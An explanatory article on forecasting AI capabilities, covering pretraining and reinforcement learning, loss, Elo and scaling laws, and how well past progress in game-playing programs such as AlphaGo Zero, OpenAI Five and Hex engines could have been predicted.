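# Forecasting AI progress from reinforcement learning and large-scale unlabelled training

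## What do the two kinds of training do, and what does a forecast predict?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Some forecasters fit curves to data from past training runs and extend the curves. Others project trends in test scores or computing power, or collect the judgements of experts and crowds. AI companies use these forecasts to decide whether an expensive training run is worth starting, and governments use them to judge how long they have to prepare.

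Most of the recent gains in AI ability come from two kinds of training. In pretraining, a system learns to predict held-back parts of a very large body of data, usually the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. Programs that play board and video games have relied heavily on RL. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through pretraining and then RL.

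### Parameters and how training changes them

Both kinds of training adjust a neural network, which is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The network's input, such as a chess position or a passage of text, is coded as numbers. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by some of its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. The parameters start out random rather than being set by hand, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

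Training needs a single number, the error, that measures how badly the network is doing. Calculus shows how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and it does this for every parameter at once. If raising one parameter by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 2, so the training program lowers that parameter a little. It also moves every other parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Then it repeats the step with a fresh batch of data, often hundreds of thousands of times. Pretraining and RL both use versions of this procedure, called gradient descent, but their error signals come from different sources.

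### Two training signals

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network gives a probability to every token that could come next. A program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more likely in that context. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself shows which token comes next. A passage of 14,000 tokens supplies about 14,000 corrections.

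In RL, the system tries something and gets a score for it, rather than copying a right answer. In a game, the score may be a single +1 for a win or −1 for a loss after hundreds of moves. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the system. For a language model, the action is a written answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and an automatic checker gives each one +1 if the final result is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

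If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right answer counts for +1.5 and each wrong one for −0.5. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of RL therefore depends on a model that can already succeed sometimes. It also provides little information, because each answer gets only one reward, and an answer in these experiments could run to about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and solution.

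That dependence fits the account in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In this account, pretraining builds a model's latent abilities, and techniques such as RL draw them out. Pachocki calls the account simplified, and newer methods blur the line between the phases.

### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers measure it on text held out of the training data, so that a model cannot do well by memorising.

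If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The loss is the average, 2 bits. The perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, which is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Changing the base of the logarithm changes the loss but not the perplexity. Natural logarithms give 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and raising *e* to that power gives 4 again.

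Differences in loss are easy to underrate because they look small on a chart. When loss is measured in natural logarithms, a fall of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens has risen by about 10%, whether the loss started at 3 or at 1. Confident mistakes also add heavily to the loss. A correct token that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits, as much as ten correct tokens that it gave a probability of one half.

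Two cautions apply when comparing losses. Text is never fully predictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, and Pachocki writes that nobody knows what it is. Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores vary with the dataset and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Suppose two models each have a total loss of 16 bits on the same sentence. If one tokenizer splits it into 8 tokens and the other into 10, the losses are 2 bits and 1.6 bits per token, even though the models predict the sentence equally well.

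### Compute, pass rate and Elo

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication or addition. Pretraining compute is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a common approximation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also uses. For each parameter and token, roughly two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

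RL is harder to capture in such a simple formula because the system has to produce its own attempts before it can learn from them. In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 chips only generated answers, and the other 16 updated the model. They measure compute in GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), which is convenient but makes the figure depend on the type of chip.

They measure ability by the pass rate, the share of attempts at a set of problems that are correct. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems it had not trained on. If 9,600 of those 16,000 attempts succeed, the pass rate is 0.60. This measure is stricter than the share of problems solved at least once, because a problem solved in only one of 16 attempts counts a sixteenth as much as one solved every time. Researchers report something similar for most benchmarks, the fixed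 sets of test problems they use to compare models.

Games call for another measure, since strength there shows only against opponents. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns a difference in rating into an expected score:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. A player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, which is a 76% chance of winning if draws are impossible. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is about 0.91. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so Elo ratings are only meaningful within one pool of players. Language models have Elo ratings too. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and each vote counts as a game.

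### Two curve shapes

Plots of these measures against compute tend to take one of two shapes. Pretraining loss usually follows a power law:

L = E + K / C^b

L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the floor, and K and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion every time compute grows by the same factor. If b is 0.05 (a number chosen for illustration), ten times the compute leaves 89% of that part, and a hundred times leaves 79%. On axes where each step multiplies by ten, the loss minus the floor makes a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the loss at higher compute. An error in the estimated floor bends the line, which matters more the further the forecast extends.

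A pass rate cannot follow a straight line for long, because it cannot exceed 1. For RL on a fixed model and fixed data, Khatri and colleagues fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

S is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. If a model starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, the curve gives about 0.24 at 100 GPU-hours, 0.40 at 1,000, 0.56 at 10,000 and just under 0.60 at 100,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds about 16 percentage points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about 3.

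Far above its midpoint, the sigmoid reduces to A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, so the remaining gap below the ceiling follows a power law. Earlier on, both curves may fit the data tolerably but imply very different ceilings, which makes forecasting difficult. Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid because its estimates changed less when they fitted different parts of a run. A power law also fits poorly at low compute because it has no lower bound, so fitting one requires discarding early measurements, and RL runs supply few measurements. Their sigmoid fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes RL gains as S-shaped, though it relies partly on the same study.

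### Four things a forecast may predict

"Forecasting AI progress" covers at least four different tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

The narrowest forecast predicts the loss of a planned training run. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a power law to their losses and extrapolates to the compute of the planned run. The developer controls nearly all the inputs and can check the prediction when the run ends. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool. It can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), but it does not depend on the RL stage that follows. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not directly correspond to anything people want done, so a forecaster can predict the loss exactly and still not know whether the model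 will be able to write a working program.

Predicting a benchmark score gets closer to what people care about, but it adds a step to the forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for safety, predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from the Elo rating, so an error in the first prediction carries into the second. Most benchmarks also saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models score near the maximum, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses a statistical model to place many benchmarks and models on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

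A scale of that kind lets forecasters predict a yearly rate of improvement. The research group Epoch AI runs one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. The figure for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year. A forecaster might predict that the 14-point rate will continue or double, but this would not specify what new things a model could do with 14 more points.

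The public mostly asks for the date of a milestone, such as the year in which AI can do a certain job as well as a trained person. To answer, a forecaster has to estimate where the milestone lies on the index and then work out when AI will reach that level. An error in the level therefore causes an error in the date. If the milestone is 7 points higher than estimated, it arrives half a year later than forecast when the index climbs 14 points a year, and 14 months later when it climbs 6.

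### From compute to dates

A scaling law, the general name for these fitted formulas, predicts the approximate loss or pass rate for a given amount of compute, but not when that compute will be available. To attach a year, a forecaster has to add how fast compute will grow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, through more chips, longer runs and better chips. If that trend continues, an ability that needs 100 times today's compute is almost three years away.

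But a scaling law fitted in one year describes that year's methods, and better algorithms and data later reach the same result with less compute. Forecasters account for this algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. The size of that gain is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that pretraining efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter opinion piece, Anson Ho also tries to include gains from training after pretraining. His personal best guess is that efficiency grows 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. In the example, with the same scaling law, the wait for a hundredfold gain in effective compute shrinks to two years at the low end of that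 interval and ten months at the high end.

Forecasters also cannot safely treat growth in compute and algorithmic progress as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may result from growing compute, because some improvements save a lot of compute only in large training runs. Anson Ho finds this plausible but far from settled, since the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and its argument extrapolates to 10^23. If the argument is right, building data centres more slowly would delay a milestone both by limiting compute and by shrinking the gains from improvements that depend on scale.

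## How does trial and error in games produce skill?

A game of backgammon between good players lasts 50 or 60 moves, and the reward comes only at the end. A program that learns from results has to work out which of those moves helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it long kept reinforcement learning from working on large tasks. Between 1991 and 2019, they developed workable solutions in a series of game-playing programs.

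### TD-Gammon and the value of a position

TD-Gammon was a small neural network that estimated the expected result of a backgammon position. It played both sides of every game. After each roll of the dice, the program scored the positions that every legal move would lead to and chose the best. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how it learned without waiting for the result. After each move, the training program compared the network's estimate for the old position with its estimate for the new one, and adjusted the parameters to bring the first closer to the second:

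Change in each parameter = α × (V_next − V_now) × slope of V_now

V is the estimated value, α is a small constant, and the slope measures how much V_now would change if the parameter being updated changed. If a position is valued at 0.60 and the next at 0.70, the update raises the first value slightly. On the last move, the actual result replaces V_next. Positions near the end of a game therefore get accurate values first, and over many games that accuracy spreads back towards the opening. The full method also applies part of each correction to earlier positions in the same game, with a smaller share for positions further back.

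The network began with random parameters, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Tesauro then added some hand-designed inputs from Neurogammon, so the strongest versions used some human knowledge. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but experts who analysed the program's moves also ranked it near the top, and many changed their own opening play because of it.

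Tesauro thought the dice helped. They forced the program into varied positions and made sure that even random games eventually ended. In a game without chance, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself.

### DQN and learning from the screen

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2013, took TD-Gammon as its starting point. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method now known as DQN, which learns directly from the pixels on the screen. DQN estimates a value, Q, for each action the player could take, and moves that value towards a target:

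Target = reward now + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If an action earns nothing now but leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 10, then with γ at 0.99 the target for the first action's value is 9.9. DQN stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, which kept it from learning only from a run of nearly identical frames. It played some Atari games better than people do.

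### The AlphaGo Zero loop

Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and the benefit of a good move may appear only much later. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's training loop.

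The loop starts with a neural network that takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1 for the expected result, though both are meaningless at first.

Before each move, a tree search tests the network's suggestions by exploring possible continuations 1,600 times. Each exploration follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the line. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest total of its average value so far and a bonus:

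Bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, so its total is 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.2, so its total is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The search tries B next. If B's average value stays high, B collects most of the visits, even though the network gave A a higher probability.

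Each move's share of the visits becomes its new, usually better, probability. A move with 960 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of 0.6. For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves at random according to these probabilities, and after that it always plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's suggestions, which provides some of the variety that dice provided for TD-Gammon.

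When the game ends, every position in it gets a label: +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

Error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the result, v is the network's value, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network give each move. The first term trains the network to predict who will win, and the second trains it to suggest the moves that the search preferred. The second term is the same kind of log loss as in pretraining, except that the target comes from the search instead of from text. If the network gave a move 0.1 and the search gave it 0.6, training raises the network's probability for that move. The next search then starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves.

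Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best. Only if it won more than 55% of these games did it take over generating the training games. A network only as strong as the current best would pass about one time in fifty. Since a 55% score corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points, the program could gain thousands of points in small steps.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved

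The first run lasted three days and used 4.9 million games of self-play. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and used 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

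| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

The 327-point gap between the top two implies an expected score of 87% for the higher-rated program. In a separate match with two hours per side, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100. The trained program still relied on search, a form of test-time compute (compute used while playing rather than while training). Without search, its rating was more than 2,000 points lower (bottom row).

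The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program overtook it within a day and went on to reach a higher level of play.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied AlphaZero, a simplified version of the loop, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They dropped the 55% test, updated a single network continuously, and trained a separate copy for each game with almost identical settings. AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, then played a match against it, winning 28 games and drawing 72 without losing any. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90–8 with two draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40.

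AlphaZero's four hours of training involved a lot of computation, because 5,000 chips were producing games, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours. The full chess run used 44 million games. The more lasting result was AlphaZero's generality. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong, whereas earlier chess and shogi programs had depended on methods built for one game.

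### Why self-play keeps getting harder

A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and can learn little from the results. If one side wins 99% of the time, a result carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when the players are equal. In self-play, a program plays against versions of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is and the results stay informative at every level. If one version overlooks a weakness, the next version can win by exploiting it. Because the opponent improves along with the learner, nobody has to design a series of harder exercises.

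Self-play also avoids a problem in language-model training, where the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. Every decisive game has a winner and a loser, so even two very weak players produce both good and bad examples.

But a program that gets better at beating its latest version doesn't necessarily get better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, it could learn to play paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors, and repeat the cycle forever. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, but the designers of programs for more complex video games took precautions against it.

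### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map that they can only partly see. Each player makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, compared with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go. OpenAI Five learned the game with RL and no tree search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to keep it from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies.

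OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, lost both its matches against professionals at a major tournament in August 2018. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to eight times more training compute, and estimated that the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games over ten months. The paper gives the compute as 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The game was restricted in several ways, including a pool of 17 characters instead of 117. When OpenAI let the public play against the program, 29 teams beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though that figure includes 3,140 games that people abandoned.

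Berner and colleagues used much of their compute to work out how to train the system. Once they had settled on a design, they trained a new copy from scratch with about a fifth of the compute, and it beat the original in more than 98% of games.

StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, has no single best strategy. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that first imitated human games and then trained in a league of many versions of itself. Some versions were trained to beat one particular rival, which exposed weaknesses that ordinary self-play might have missed. Each version experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days. AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, although it could see the whole visible map without moving a camera. MaNa later beat a less-trained version that had to move the camera. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement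 learning* reports that by October 2019 a newer AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

### What games supply that most tasks lack

All these programs had a clear reward, a fast and exact simulator, and as much new experience as their owners could pay for. Experiments with OpenAI Five show how much a clear reward and a large supply of new experience matter.

Winning is a clear reward in Dota 2, but it comes only at the end of a game. The program's designers therefore added small rewards for things that good players generally want, such as gold, and penalties for dying. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only wins, the program still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, but it needed far more games. Choosing the extra rewards requires someone who knows the game well.

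Fresh data mattered even more than they expected. Using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. When each piece was used about six times, the program stopped improving before it reached the level of the hand-written opponent. RL of this kind has to keep generating new attempts, which is easy when a simulator can run thousands of games at once. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that a program can play unlimited games of backgammon, but one that learns to trade may have only a fixed record of past prices.

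AlphaZero also needed the exact rules so that its search could look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead learned its own model of what would follow each move. It matched AlphaZero at board games and also played Atari games, but it still needed a working copy of each game to practise on.

### Sparse rewards, stalls and jumps

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game, the player has to climb down ladders, cross gaps and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. DQN usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes picks one at random. If reaching the key took 20 correct choices in a row from 4 options each (illustrative but modest numbers), random play would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until then every reward is zero, so DQN's learned values can't guide it towards the key. DQN scored zero on the game in results published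 in 2015.

One remedy is to start closer to the reward. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) used training games that started from points human players had reached, and substantially improved on earlier methods. In the example above, starting two choices from the key raises the chance of reaching it by luck to one in 16. The method requires human players who can reach those points and a simulator that can restart from them. Another remedy is to add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. DeepMind's Agent57, which used that idea among others, passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set in 2020.

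Sparse rewards can also make a learning curve look flat for a long time and then rise abruptly, even when nothing about the training changes. In the simplest case, a program chooses a winning strategy with probability p and otherwise earns nothing. When p is tiny, the program rarely tries the strategy and so rarely gets a reward to learn from. Each success makes the next more likely. If a single parameter controls p through an S-shaped function, basic RL raises p at an average rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². As a result, p stays below 10% for about 97% of the time it takes to rise from 0.1% to 90%.

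A program can also learn to avoid something it needs to try. In Dota 2, a powerful creature called Roshan killed OpenAI Five's characters early in training, so the program learned to stay away, even after it had become strong enough to win. The designers solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each game, which sometimes made it easy to kill. Berner and colleagues do not report a clear jump in skill from such a discovery. The program's skill did rise faster late in training, but they attribute this partly to a new version of the game and a new action they had given the program.

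AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, by contrast, rose smoothly, even though its skills appeared at very different times. After 3 hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners study early. Go strength depends on many such skills, so no single one moved the rating much, whereas the first points in *Montezuma's Revenge* all depend on reaching one key.

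## Could progress in games have been predicted?

Chess and Go have the longest records of measured ability in AI, so we can use them to check whether extrapolating from past progress would have given correct forecasts. Experiments on smaller games then show what such forecasts depend on.

### Fifty points a year in chess

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000, and the world champion Garry Kasparov was rated about 2,800 in the late 1990s. At 50 points a year, programs would close that gap in 16 years, by 1996. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. This estimate relies partly on hindsight, since the 50-point rate draws on years after the match. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles had calculated a rate of about 40 points a year, which would move the date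 to the year 2000. That is still a good result for a 20-year forecast, though a modest change in the rate shifted the date by four years.

IBM's engineers needed their own forecast to decide how much hardware to build. They assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, later found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power across chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Over that period, the programs gained 37.6 points a year and their computing power grew 38% a year. On a logarithmic scale, 38% growth is 0.14 of a tenfold increase, so computing power would account for 34 of the 37.6 points.

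Thompson and colleagues' fit probably gives compute too much credit. Software improved in the same years as hardware, so a line fitted to rating against compute includes the gains from both. A better test is to play old and new programs against each other with varying amounts of thinking time. The online post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with versions of Stockfish, in fast games, and attributed 30–50% of progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms. Grace's noisier data also suggest that compute accounts for about half. If Thompson and colleagues' fit were causal, progress would nearly stop when compute stopped growing, whereas the other estimates imply that it would continue at about half speed or better.

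Chess progress was also fairly smooth. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. One jump in 2008 was worth four years. Part of it came from faster test machines, which the association introduced just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. But two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, so some of the gain was real.

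### AlphaGo and the trend in Go

Go programs improved less steadily. Their strength is usually measured in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player starts with, each of which makes up for about one amateur rank. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. But in one yearly challenge against strong young players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and during another period it stayed the same for three years.

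By 2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would make up those four stones by about 2018. This estimate is crude, because one handicap win is weak evidence of the true gap, but it is only two years later than AlphaGo's win against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and got a date of 2015, one year too early.

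Expert opinion was more scattered. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought Go might take a hundred years or longer. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, guessed about ten years, which was nearly right. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed ten years in 2014. That same year Jonathan Schaeffer, a veteran of game-playing AI, thought it plausible that a program would soon beat the best players, and in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a nearly perfect poker program, predicted it would take five years at most. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* reported that a win over a professional had been expected to take at least another decade. The claim that AlphaGo shocked the experts rests on a handful of quotations, and Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that he knew of no rigorous survey behind such statements.

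Brundage, writing the day before the Lee Sedol match, argued that compute and effort explained much of AlphaGo's jump in strength. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He found no earlier Go program with more than about 36 processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics chips. AlphaGo's smallest reported version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware raised the same program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas individuals or pairs had written many of the leading programs.

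Brundage then extended the relation between graphics chips and rating to the longer thinking time of the coming match, and got a rating of around 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo won the match, but DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime, so we can't judge the projection by the result.

One weakness in his argument, which he partly acknowledges, is that AlphaGo's networks outplayed every earlier program even without tree search, so the method mattered too. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance, and concludes that small technical steps can produce large jumps in ability.

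The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the old trend described small teams with modest hardware. To predict AlphaGo's date, forecasters also had to predict that Google would put far more people and chips on the problem, which they couldn't have inferred from Go ratings. Progress after that first AlphaGo is harder to fit to any earlier trend. By DeepMind's own ratings, the AlphaGo Zero of October 2017 was about 2,000 points stronger than the AlphaGo of October 2015. Chess programs took about four decades to gain that much. Method, network size and training time all changed between those versions, so the ratings can't show how much each contributed.

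### Hex: from small boards to large ones

Experiments can separate these causes by holding most of them constant. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the programs during training and played them against each other. Ratings were measured relative to an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards, whose rating was set to zero.

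For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any program had reached. On every board these best ratings start flat, near random play, then climb in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play. One formula describes the climb on all seven boards:

Rating = 510 × log₁₀(compute in FLOP) − 430 × board width − 4,400

The rating reaches zero, which means perfect play, at about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP on an 8×8 board and about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP on a 9×9 board. Each extra row and column therefore multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points on any board, until play is perfect.

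When Jones fitted the formula to the smaller boards only, it predicted the results on larger boards well, and the error fell rapidly as Jones added more small boards to the fit. Most scaling laws predict how a bigger model will do at the same task, whereas this one predicted results on a harder task. Jones had wondered whether ratings would spike when a program found some key insight, but saw no such spikes, and warns that this may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

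A Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws a number of random values proportional to its compute and the highest value wins. Perhaps a Hex program in effect holds a pool of strategies that grows with compute, and the program with the best strategy wins. Jones treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone finds the same pattern in other games.

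Jones also varied how many positions the programs searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times the compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. A forecaster can therefore let today's program search about 15 times as long to estimate how well a program trained with ten times the compute will play without the extra search.

### Connect Four and Pentago

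Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They also showed why Elo ratings suit this kind of forecast. Give each player a strength such that someone with twice the opponent's strength has an expected score of two-thirds. Elo is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is the same thing as a power law in strength:

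Strength ∝ compute^0.55

The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore scores about 59% in Connect Four and 70% in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that the type of game or the design of the networks might be the cause.

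Neumann and Gros found that, with abundant compute, strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing the exponent for compute, 0.55, by 0.88 implies that the best network size should grow as the compute budget to the power of about 0.62, and the best networks in their experiments followed this trend. With ten times the compute, the best network would be about four times as large. If the same trend applied to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's networks would be up to a hundred times too small. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different kind of network.

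They also measured the networks' error on positions that a perfect solver had labelled. This error is the closest thing in these games to pretraining loss, and it predicted playing strength poorly.

### When the score is only points

Many tasks have no opponent, so researchers report the average reward instead. Average reward is a poor measure to extrapolate because the task's designer decides what earns points. In the video game StarPilot, a player gets 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging. Going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill, so the score can rise sharply without a comparable change in the rate of learning.

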